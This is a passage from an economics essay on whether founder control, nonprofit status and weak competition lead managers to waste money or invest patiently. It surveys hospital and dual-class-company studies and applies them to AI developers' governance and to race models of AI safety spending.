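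Even if the plant results are right, they describe hired managers with little of their own money at stake. In one sample of large American companies, 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of the firm. A founder who keeps control through unequal voting shares is just as safe from takeovers, but usually loses far more if the company is badly run.

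## Does founder control produce slack or patience?

Dual-class shares give some holders more voting power than their financial stake alone would, so a founder can sell most of a company and still control it. According to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), about 10 per cent of American companies that went public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35 per cent in 2025. The increase came mainly from founder-led technology companies, and several companies that develop frontier AI have dual-class shares.

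### How votes come apart from money

In the usual arrangement, the public buys shares with one vote each and the founder keeps shares with ten. A founder who owns a fraction f of the company then has this fraction of the votes:

10f ÷ (1 + 9f)

A founder with a tenth of the shares holds 1 ÷ 1.9, or 52.6 per cent, of the votes. Any stake above one-eleventh, about 9.1 per cent, gives a majority.

| Founder's share of the company | Founder's share of the votes | Gap between the two | Votes divided by money | Founder's loss when the company wastes $100 |
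|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 points | 1.8 | $50 |
| 30% | 81.1% | 51.1 points | 2.7 | $30 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 points | 5.3 | $10 |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 points | 6.9 | $5 |

Suppose the company could spend 100 million dollars on a project that would earn nothing but would give the founder enjoyment worth 15 million dollars. A founder with 30 per cent of the shares would lose 30 million and turn it down. After selling down to 10 per cent, the founder would lose only 10 million and go ahead. The other shareholders would lose 90 million and could not outvote the founder. A hired manager with hardly any shares would lose even less money, but might be fired.

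*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, is about controllers who own little of the company. It examines rules that would make them keep a minimum share of the equity.

Researchers compare a founder's share of the votes with their share of the equity, using either the difference between the two or their ratio. When the founder in the table sells down from 30 to 10 per cent of the equity, the difference shrinks but the ratio nearly doubles. Two studies using different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the sale made the problem worse.

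### Waste or patience

The case for founder control is that some good projects look bad for years. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) in which a founder can choose a project that shows good results quickly or a more valuable one with poor early results. If outside shareholders hold the votes, the founder may lose control after poor early results, so even a capable founder may choose the quick project. Voting control removes that risk, but it also lets an incapable founder shirk.

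In an invented example, a capable founder chooses between a quick project worth 100 and a slow one worth 150 if completed. The slow project has an even chance of looking like a failure halfway through. If it does, investors replace the founder and sell what is left for 40. The slow project is therefore worth only 95 on average, and the founder chooses the quick one.

With voting control, a capable founder finishes the slow project and the company gains 50. But an incapable founder may also insist on a slow project, which is worth only 60. If investors cannot tell capable founders from incapable ones, and both kinds would choose the quick project if they lacked control, then giving founders control raises expected value only if at least 44 per cent of founders are capable.

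Insulation from shareholders can therefore produce good long projects, bad long projects or a quiet life, and outsiders may be unable to tell which for years. Chemmanur and Jiao predict that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are worth most. The recent concentration of dual-class shares in technology fits this prediction, but it could also arise because founders there have the bargaining power to demand control.

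### How insiders spend the money

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied 503 American companies between 1995 and 2003. Insiders (officers and directors) held on average 67 per cent of the votes and 39 per cent of the financial stake. The table gives the estimated change when the ratio of insiders' votes to their financial stake rises by one standard deviation, or about 1.5 to 2.

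| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value to outside shareholders of an extra dollar of cash in the company | Down 8 cents |
| Value to them of an extra dollar of capital spending | Down 27 cents |
| Chief executive's yearly pay, which averaged $3.5 million | Up $1.05 million |
| Share-price reaction when the company announces an acquisition | Down 1 percentage point |
| Chance that the reaction is negative | Up 6 points |

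Companies with a high ratio also persisted with acquisitions that investors disliked. Among the quarter of deals that investors received worst, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3 per cent where the ratio was lowest and 0.6 per cent where it was highest. Acquisitions still raised the buyer's share price by 1.4 per cent on average, so most of these companies were not destroying value with every purchase.

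Bad acquisitions and unprofitable capital spending suggest empire building rather than a quiet life. But in *Incentives vs. Control*, an earlier study of many of the same companies, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick linked greater voting control to slower sales growth and lower spending on plant, research and advertising, and concluded that entrenched managers underinvest. The two results are compatible, because a company can invest too little overall and still choose badly when it does invest. Masulis and colleagues also measured the value of capital spending only in years when it rose by at least 5 per cent, so their test could not detect managers who avoided investing altogether.

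Neither study shows that voting control causes these problems. Masulis and colleagues acknowledge that something they could not observe might explain both the share structure and the spending. Their result for cash is weak in the full sample but much stronger among companies whose insiders hold at least half the votes.

A more basic problem is that the ratio rises both when insiders hold more votes and when they hold less of the company. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, separated the two. In simple comparisons, a company's value rose with insiders' financial stake and fell with their votes. They then tried to isolate cause and effect with traits that predicted dual-class shares, such as whether the company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira report that the harm from votes then lost nearly all its statistical significance, while the benefit of a financial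 stake mostly remained. They also doubt the method, because such a company often has a founding family, which could affect its value directly.

This is modest evidence that insiders spend more carefully when they pay for more of the waste. But a larger stake can make them too cautious. Adams and Ferreira describe research by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka on 142 established companies that adopted dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. At the companies where insiders then sold at least 2 per cent of the equity, profitability and capital spending rose, and the companies sold businesses outside their main line of work. Those insiders kept control but became less cautious, and the changes do not look like slack.

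### Do the benefits fade?

Founder control might produce patience at first and slack later. A founder's knowledge matters most when a company is young, and the founder's financial stake usually falls as the company grows. In an earlier article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel argued for sunset clauses that end unequal voting after a fixed time.

Share prices fit this account. Adams and Ferreira report that Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class companies were worth on average 3.20 times the book value of their assets, compared with 2.81 for the others. The advantage lasted about six years and then became a discount of about 0.2. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early advantage. The later discount was concentrated in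 companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened.

Investors' excitement might explain part of this. Excited investors may pay a high price for a company and also accept the founder's terms, and the advantage will disappear when their excitement fades. Cremers and colleagues accept that this may be true alongside their own explanation.

Kim and Michaely studied company performance as well as investors' reactions. They found that as dual-class companies matured, their profit margins, innovation and labour productivity fell behind those of single-class companies. In their data on 920 companies, summarised by Adams and Ferreira, share prices rose by about 3.5 per cent when young companies announced a change to dual-class shares, and fell when mature ones did. When mature companies announced that they would give all shares equal votes, their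 share prices rose by 4.4 per cent.

The quiet life hypothesis predicts this fall in relative productivity, but part of the fall could be a selection effect like the one Backus looked for among concrete plants. If buyers take over badly run single-class companies while badly run dual-class companies survive, the average single-class company will pull ahead even if no founder becomes lazier. That would still be a drawback of founder control, but it would come from weak companies lasting longer rather than from managers slackening with age.

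A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, also described by Adams and Ferreira, found that buyers acquired 16 per cent of 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital, compared with 32 per cent of similar single-class ones. But chief executives resigned or were replaced at nearly the same yearly rate in both groups, 7.0 and 7.6 per cent, and poor performance accounted for a similar share of departures.

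Adams and Ferreira likewise found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies, in a sample of 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. These findings count against the idea that founders use their votes to stay in the job longer. They are weaker evidence about slack, because a chief executive can run a company wastefully for five years and still leave on schedule. Many chief executives of dual-class companies also have few votes, because a parent company or a family has voting control.

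Founders seldom give up their extra votes. Kim and Michaely found that only 15 per cent of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal voting by the end of their study. About two-thirds of the companies had sunset clauses to end the extra votes, but most took effect only when the founder transferred or sold shares, which left the timing to the founder.

### Who holds the votes at AI developers

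| Company | Who holds the extra votes | Share of votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than 50% | Less than 15% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% together | Less than 15% together |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 42% |
| Anthropic | Its seven co-founders | 50.1% together | None through the share that carries these votes |

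SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the source of Musk's voting figure, also states that holders of the ten-vote shares have the right to elect a majority of the board. The company planned to use the exemptions from governance rules that Nasdaq allows when one person has control.

Musk has the most secure control of anyone in the table, but also the most to lose from waste. A dollar that SpaceX wastes costs him about 42 cents, while a dollar that Meta wastes costs Zuckerberg less than 15. Musk's share of the votes is about 2 times his share of the equity, slightly below the average of 2.2 in Masulis and colleagues' sample, and Zuckerberg's is more than 3.3 times. The comparison is rough because the sample's figures cover all insiders together. Alphabet differs because its chief executive since 2019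 has been a hired manager rather than Page or Brin. He answers to the two founders, who have enough money at stake to watch him closely if they choose to.

At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, a company owned by the co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). A founder with ten-vote shares needs at least a 9.1 per cent stake for a majority when all other shares carry one vote, but Anthropic's founders have a majority whatever their stake. Waste costs them money only through the ordinary shares they also own. However, their votes elect only three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four.

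Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside investors, own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company but have no general vote. If they had one, they might be the shareholders best able to monitor the managers. Suppliers do have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing. These rights could restrain spending much as debt does in Jensen's theory, but Zinner notes that their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

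OpenAI has no comparable founder majority. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, retains control, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026), which reported the company's first step towards a stock-market listing in June.

### Meta's losses on Reality Labs

Meta's spending on Reality Labs, its division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is the best-known example of a founder spending against investors' wishes. The division had operating losses of about 64 billion dollars from 2020 to 2024, and its yearly loss grew from 6.6 billion to 17.7 billion over that period.

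In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, publicly urged the company to limit spending on Reality Labs to $5 billion a year and to cut staff. Within six months Meta had announced about 21,000 job cuts, but the losses at Reality Labs kept growing. Zuckerberg could ignore the proposed spending limit because no group of shareholders could outvote him.

The wish for a quiet life is a poor explanation for a manager who starts a difficult new business, quarrels with investors about it and dismisses thousands of people elsewhere in the company. Empire building, attachment to a favourite project or patience could each still explain this behaviour.

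The size of a loss does not show whether it reflects slack or patience, because a company has to count most research as a cost long before it earns anything from it. Suppose a project loses 10 billion a year for ten years and then earns a steady profit forever. If investors could earn 8 per cent elsewhere, the project is worthwhile only if it later earns at least 11.6 billion a year. A good project that will earn 25 billion a year and a bad one that will earn 5 billion a year would both show a loss of 100 billion after ten years.

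Zuckerberg's own stake provides a little more evidence. He owned less than 15 per cent of Meta, so his share of the 64 billion was below 10 billion, but still billions of dollars. He probably either expected the project to pay or valued it very highly for other reasons. Better evidence would be whether Meta set targets in advance and dropped the parts that missed them, and whether the division could have done the same work for less. A patient founder would care about both, but one who mainly enjoyed the project or wanted a larger company might not.

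Meta's spending on AI is even harder to interpret. Its capital spending rose from about 39 billion dollars in 2024 to about 72 billion in 2025, largely to build data centres and buy computing equipment. Founder control may have helped Meta spend more or sooner, but companies without a controlling founder, such as Microsoft, have also spent heavily on data centres.

### Paying for safety, or refusing to

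A founder who controls a company but owns only a small share of it bears little of the cost of either waste or caution. Suppose that delaying a model for more testing would cost a developer 1 billion dollars in profit, and that the founder would personally give up at most 200 million to make the model safer. A founder with a 10 per cent stake would lose 100 million and order the delay, and the other shareholders would lose 900 million without being able to prevent it. A founder with a 42 per cent stake would lose 420 million, and so would not order the delay.

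The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from this kind of pressure. A founder who cares about safety can use that protection to hold back a profitable model, just as Zuckerberg used his to keep funding Reality Labs.

Some shareholders may want more caution than the founder does, since a serious accident could damage other companies they own, but the same votes let the founder refuse. The board may not insist on caution either. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Jiang and Laux in which directors who serve shareholders often let a chief executive with a strong vision pursue a plan they think is wrong, because being overruled would make the executive less motivated. At SpaceX, Musk can also choose the directors.

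Voting control does not protect a company from competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing that its founders can largely run it indefinitely. But he also thought the filing played down how much the company would pay for safety, and he noted that it made slowing development conditional on the rest of the industry slowing too. A prospectus has to appeal to investors, so its wording is weak evidence of what the founders would do if a delay became expensive. The condition about the rest of the industry is stronger evidence, because a founder with a majority of the votes can overrule shareholders but cannot stop customers from leaving for a rival's newer model.

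If those rivals fell behind, the founder would face little pressure from either owners or competitors. Giroud and Mueller found the most slack where both pressures were weak, though they studied mostly hired managers. A founder with a large stake would still have a financial reason to avoid waste, but would also lose more money from every delay for safety. As founders sell their shares, both waste and safety cost them less, and how they spend the company's money depends more on their own preferences.

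## How do nonprofits spend a surplus?

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to anyone who controls it, a rule economists call the nondistribution constraint. The rule covers most American hospitals, many universities and the OpenAI Foundation. The people who run a nonprofit lose none of their own money when it wastes some, unlike a founder with even a small stake in a company. Nonprofits are therefore a good place to see what managers do with a rent that no owner can claim. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals often treat similar patients in the same towns.

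### Less reason to cheat, less reason to save

According to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the leading economic explanation of nonprofits is still the theory of contract failure, which Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. A family choosing a nursing home cannot see how the staff will treat a patient at night, so it cannot write a contract that guarantees good care. The family has some reason to trust the managers of a nonprofit home more, because they cannot keep the money saved by poor care, as the owner of a for-profit home can.

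Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, showed that even an entirely selfish founder may choose nonprofit status, because customers, donors and staff will offer better terms to a founder who has less to gain from exploiting them later. The founder can still spend a surplus on perquisites, but Alchian and Kessel observed that these are worth less than cash. Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, adds that the appeal of perquisites may fade faster than that of cash as the sums grow.

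Suppose a nursing home could save $100,000 a year by cutting its night staff without anyone noticing, and its manager would pay $60,000 to avoid the guilt. A manager who owns the home comes out $40,000 ahead and makes the cut. A nonprofit manager can spend the savings only on things like a nicer office, worth perhaps $40,000 to them, and so keeps the night staff. Now suppose the home could save the same amount by replacing a weak head of department, and the manager would pay just as much to avoid the quarrel. An owner would still make the change, but a nonprofit manager would not. The limit on how nonprofit managers can spend a surplus therefore discourages good savings as much as it discourages those that harm patients.

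Some evidence supports the protective effect. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) cites one study in which nonprofit nursing homes used fewer sedatives than for-profit ones, and another in which church-owned homes employed a higher proportion of registered nurses. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that when hospitals became less able to borrow, patient deaths rose more at for-profit hospitals. But contract failure does not explain every nonprofit. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that rankings now give students plenty of information about universities, and that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients can't easily judge the work.

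Nonprofit managers also face less pressure from boards and potential acquirers. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found that nonprofit hospitals had larger boards than for-profit ones, with more employee members and less industry expertise. Their chief executives' pay and job security depended less on results. Nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were half as likely to be acquired as similar for-profits, so the capital-market discipline that Alchian and Kessel relied on is weak among nonprofit hospitals.

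Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argued that nonprofits with weak governance tend to turn into something like workers' cooperatives, run for the benefit of their elite staff. He saw signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches, though all of them still did their basic work reasonably well. He thought competition was probably why they still did that work reasonably well. If so, a nonprofit sheltered from competition might do worse.

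### Newhouse's hospital

Managers who cannot take the surplus home might spend it on the nonprofit's work. *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions* (Newhouse, 1969) models a hospital run this way. Nobody can judge its administrator by profit, so Newhouse assumed that the administrator's salary and promotion depend on the hospital's prestige, which comes partly from its size and even more from its quality. Doctors also influence spending, and they want good equipment and a free bed whenever a patient needs one. The people in charge therefore provide the most and best care they can while covering their costs.

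Run this way, the monopolist in the earlier examples would serve 80 patients at its cost of 20 each, instead of 40 at a price of 60, and its rent of 1,600 would disappear. Now suppose that spending k more on each patient raises the price patients will pay by 6√k. The hospital can then treat this many patients without making a loss:

80 + 6√k − k

| Extra spending on quality, per patient | Patients treated |
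|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 89 |
| 25 | 85 |
| 49 | 73 |

Better care attracts patients at first, but eventually its cost drives them away. Managers who cared only about how many patients they treated would spend 9 per patient on quality. Managers who also cared about quality might spend 25 per patient and treat 85 patients instead of 89. If a donor then gave the hospital 1,020, these managers could treat about 96 patients at the same quality, or still treat 85 and raise spending on quality to 49 per patient. Either way, they would spend the whole gift on care.

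Unlike the quiet life hypothesis, this model gives managers who value care as much reason as an owner to avoid waste, because a wasted dollar could have paid for more or better care. But they may spend too much on quality that brings prestige. Newhouse cited a finding that 30 per cent of the 777 American hospitals equipped for open-heart surgery had not performed any in the year studied. Newhouse also expected donations and tax breaks to keep badly run hospitals open, and saw little reason for managers to economise if insurers repaid whatever a hospital spent.

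Economists have not settled on this model or any other, as Malani, Philipson and David acknowledge in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*. Some suspect that many nonprofits are for-profits in disguise, which act like any other business but get the tax exemption. The theories differ on what happens to an extra dollar. In Newhouse's model, the nonprofit spends it on care. A for-profit in disguise would keep it as profit, and slack managers would let costs rise.

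### A windfall in California

In 1990 California began paying hospitals more to treat the poor. Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) traces what they did with the money. A hospital qualified if at least 25 per cent of its costs came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It then received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. The payments raised revenue by about 45 per cent at the hospitals that qualified in the first year.

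Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Private hospitals sought the newly profitable Medicaid patients, and the share of Medicaid patients treated at public hospitals fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The programme did little to make uninsured patients more profitable, and the share of them treated at public hospitals rose from 38 to 48 per cent. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded about equally. This is evidence against the idea that nonprofit managers are too comfortable to pursue an opportunity, but it also casts doubt on their altruism.

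| Hospital | What happened to each $100 of extra payments |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Net worth rose by $85 |
| For-profit | Net worth rose by $100 |
| Public | Local government cut its subsidy by about $100 |

The difference between 85 and 100 dollars was not statistically significant. Both kinds of private hospital put most of the money into financial assets, and neither significantly increased its buildings and equipment. Duggan also found that infant mortality did not fall more in areas where more Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

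The public hospitals gained nothing because their owners took the windfall. Duggan attributed this to a soft budget constraint. The term usually describes an organisation that expects a rescue when it overspends, but here the owners took a gain instead of covering a loss. A hospital that expects its owner to take any gain has little reason to pursue one.

Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones. The result counts against Newhouse's model, in which managers would have spent the money on care. But the managers may have been saving for a bad year or a later project, and the data end only five years after the programme began. The result also counts against the simplest version of the quiet life hypothesis, because hospitals that received more money did not have significantly higher costs. If the windfall made managers' lives easier, it probably did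 so by giving them larger reserves against future trouble.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. RevCycleIntelligence's *Nonprofit Hospitals Offer Less Charity Care Despite Rising Profits* reports a study in which each extra dollar of profit was associated with $1.73 more in cash reserves at nonprofit hospitals and $1.92 more at for-profit ones. Charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for people who cannot pay, rose by a few cents per extra dollar at for-profits and did not change significantly at nonprofits. These are only correlations, and other money must also have been coming in, because one dollar of profit cannot add $1.73 to reserves.

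### Does market power pay for charity?

Rents from weak competition differ from government windfalls, and American courts have had to consider them when nonprofit hospitals wanted to merge. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a judge accepted that a merger of the city's two largest hospitals would lessen competition but refused to block it, reasoning that nonprofits would not use their power to raise prices. In *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, Capps, Carlton and David (2017) cite several studies of mergers after which nonprofits did raise prices, then test the better defence that a nonprofit might charge insured patients more and use the money to treat people who cannot pay.

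They compared nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in California from 2001 to 2011, measuring the market concentration each hospital faced with a Herfindahl index based on where patients lived and which hospitals they used. Because the dollar value of charity care depends on list prices and accounting habits, they also measured how much inpatient care hospitals gave to uninsured and indigent patients, weighted by complexity.

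Insured patients paid more in concentrated markets, so hospitals there probably earned rents. But charity care did not rise more with concentration at nonprofits than at for-profits on any measure, and one measure, charity care plus unpaid bills, rose more at for-profits. Nonprofits were also no more likely than for-profits to respond to weaker competition by offering unprofitable services. For trauma and burn care, the link between concentration and offering the service was stronger at for-profits.

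Nonprofits had 65 per cent of the hospital beds in the data but provided only 55 per cent of the inpatient care for the uninsured. Public hospitals had 16 per cent of the beds and provided about a third of that care.

This is the closest any of the hospital studies comes to testing whether a sheltered organisation spends its rent on its cause. But hospitals in concentrated markets differ in other ways, and a rent might pay for research or teaching instead of charity. Klein (2007), in *The Nature of the (Nonprofit) Firm*, describes evidence on the other side from a study by Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols. They found that nonprofits facing more competition from for-profit hospitals offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones, while for-profits offered much the same services whatever their for-profit rivals did. Horwitz and Nichols thought this fitted Newhouse's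 model better than the idea that nonprofits are for-profits in disguise. Their finding suggests that competition can stop a nonprofit from doing work it would otherwise choose to do, even if the nonprofits in California did not expand that work when competition was weaker.

### Good and bad years in the stock market

Many nonprofits own shares, so their income rises and falls for reasons unrelated to their patients or students. Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015) found in *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* that hospitals' capital spending rose by 10 to 28 cents for every dollar they received from financial assets, even though investment returns shouldn't determine whether a hospital buys equipment it needs. According to the Tuck School of Business's *Handle With Care*, much of the extra spending went on equipment such as scanners, and about two-thirds of the effect came in the second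 year.

This could mean that doctors and managers buy what they like when nobody has to approve a loan. But the effect was larger at hospitals with more debt or smaller financial assets, so some of them had probably been waiting for money to buy equipment they needed. Earlier studies found a similar response at companies owned by shareholders. Liew and Murphy (2024), in *Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017*, found that for-profit hospitals also invested more after a tax cut left them with more cash relative to nonprofits.

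Dranove and colleagues used the 2008 stock market collapse to test the effect of losses instead, comparing nonprofit hospitals that lost a lot of money with those that lost little. They found that the losses were unrelated to local unemployment. A for-profit in disguise would already have been maximizing profit, so it would have had no reason to change its prices or services. A hospital that had been giving up profit to help patients might have given up less, and one with slack managers might have cut costs.

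| Possible response to larger losses | Average nonprofit hospital | Nationally ranked and main teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | No | Probably, compared with the earlier trend |
| Lower cost per patient | No | No |
| Less charity care | No | Possibly |
| Fewer unprofitable services | Yes | Too few hospitals to tell |

The unprofitable services were trauma care, psychiatric emergency care and outpatient treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Hospitals had offered a little over a third of these on average, and a loss of average size lowered that share by 2 percentage points. This is the best evidence that surpluses had helped pay for the hospitals' mission, since hospitals that lost money dropped some services that had needed a subsidy. It is also the only one of the four results for the average hospital that remains significant after adjusting for the number of tests,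 but a joint test of all four is not significant.

The ranked and teaching hospitals, less than a tenth of the total, probably had the most market power. Those with the riskiest investments were lowering their prices relative to similar hospitals before 2008, and stopped after the collapse. They may have been passing some of their gains on to insured patients, as Newhouse's model would allow, but the evidence is statistically marginal.

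Costs may have stayed the same because hospitals had little slack to cut, or because the losses never put managers under pressure. Hospitals' net assets fell by roughly a tenth of a year's operating costs, which most could survive without confronting anyone. The Minnesota mines found their savings when they were at risk of closing, and few of these hospitals faced that risk.

Universities reacted quite differently. Dranove and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Brown and others, who found that an endowment loss equal to 10 per cent of a university's budget reduced the number of tenure-track faculty by about 3 per cent that year and about 6 per cent the next. Universities also cut support staff but did not raise tuition unusually fast.

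These cuts seem much larger than the lost income required. If a university spends 5 per cent of its endowment each year, a loss of that size reduces its annual budget by only half of 1 per cent. Universities could have protected their faculty for years by drawing on the rest of the endowment. Their leaders may have feared further losses or had trouble raising cash. But they may also have valued a large endowment for its own sake, in which case more savings would do less for teaching and research than donors might expect. Glaeser and Shleifer note that universities have been retaining their income for centuries.

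### Average dollars and extra dollars

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals look more different when economists compare their whole budgets. Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners* (2026) matched hospitals by size, patients and several other traits, using data from 2012 to 2017.

| | Nonprofits compared with similar for-profits |
|---|---|
| Investment in land and buildings | 104% higher |
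| Cash | About six times as much |
| Administrative wage costs | About 26% higher |
| Charity care | About 36% higher |
| Share of spending on patient care and other mission work | About 2.5 percentage points higher |
| Operating margin | About 5 percentage points lower |

The extra charity care is small. If a for-profit hospital spent 2 million dollars out of every 100 million on it, a similar nonprofit would spend about 2.7 million. The spending on buildings could reflect empire building or an effort to serve more patients, and the data cannot separate the two. The result for administrative wages is the least certain, because it comes mainly from the largest hospitals and depends on the statistical method.

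Part of the gap in cash may exist because a for-profit hospital can send its profits to a parent company. Eighty-nine hospitals in the data changed from nonprofit to for-profit, and their cash fell by about $20 million in the first year, or about 60 per cent of what a typical one had held. The researchers could not trace the money. Some of it may have repaid debt, but the speed of the fall suggests that the hospitals had not needed all of it for their work.

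Patients may be worse off when a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients, and that nearby nonprofits then had more emergency visits. Converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees.

Ownership seems to affect how much mission work a hospital does, even though nonprofits and for-profits use an extra dollar in much the same way. This could happen if managers first pay for the amount of charity care they consider right, then save what is left. Dranove and colleagues similarly argue that a hospital already giving as much as it thinks useful would not give more if it became richer.

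| Evidence | Mission | Reserves | Buildings and equipment | Were nonprofits different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan: extra payments | No measurable gain | Most of the money | No significant change | No |
| Capps and colleagues: market power | No extra charity care relative to for-profits | Not studied | Not studied | No |
| Adelino and colleagues: investment income | Not studied | Not studied | 10 to 28 cents per dollar | No |
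| Dranove and colleagues: investment losses | Some unprofitable services closed | Losses lasted for years | Not studied | No for-profits in the study |
| Brookings: matched hospitals | Somewhat more | Much more cash | About twice the investment | Yes |

No study of nonprofits that gained money or market power found that the gain clearly increased their mission work, while the study of losses found that some of that work shrank. The studies cover different hospitals and decades, so this asymmetry is only suggestive. A surplus can also serve executives' interests without raising their pay, because a hospital with large reserves is easier to run.

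Outside regulators may provide some of the oversight that owners would. Brookings scored each state on four kinds of regulation, such as whether its attorney general reviews hospital sales and whether hospitals must report their community benefits in detail. Nonprofit hospitals in states with more of these rules had better operating margins, paid doctors in administrative jobs less, and gave more charity care. States that regulate more may differ in other ways, so the rules may not be the cause. But cash also fell less after a conversion if the attorney general had reviewed the deal, by about $15 million compared with $38 million without a review.

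## When competitive pressure eases, does safety get more of the money?

Nonprofit hospitals that gained money or market power did not clearly put the gains toward their mission. A common argument about AI is that developers skimp on safety because they fear falling behind, so AI would be safer if there were fewer developers or if they agreed to slow down. This assumes that developers, unlike the hospitals, would put the gains from weaker competition toward safety. Economists and AI researchers have explained in some detail why a race harms safety. They have paid less attention to what managers would do once the race stopped, and most of the evidence on that comes from other industries.

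### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

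A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more likely by d to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance:

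(s × e) ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

Safety is therefore μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the risks of its own AI.

The table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when e is 0.5. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

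| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

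The model leaves out managers' preference for a quiet life. In it, precautions slow a team down but require no money or effort and cause no arguments with colleagues. A team without rivals has no need for speed, so it would take every precaution.

This changes if safety is also a burden to the people in charge. Suppose the burden equals s², so that each increase in safety is harder than the last. A team without rivals now chooses a safety level of 0.5, because beyond that point the added burden outweighs the added safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Two such teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's would choose 0.2 when μ is 1 and e is 0.5. Removing the rival still helps a lot, but it no longer makes the AI safe.

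### What a company without rivals would do

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a fuller case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Their definition of responsible development includes safety tests, delays to unsafe releases and a willingness to abandon projects. All of this takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to market gains a lasting advantage. One company saves time by cutting safety, and the others follow to keep up. They end up in roughly the same positions, but with riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem because each company acts in its own interest, yet all of them would prefer a different result.

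Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be small, in which case companies have less reason to race. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

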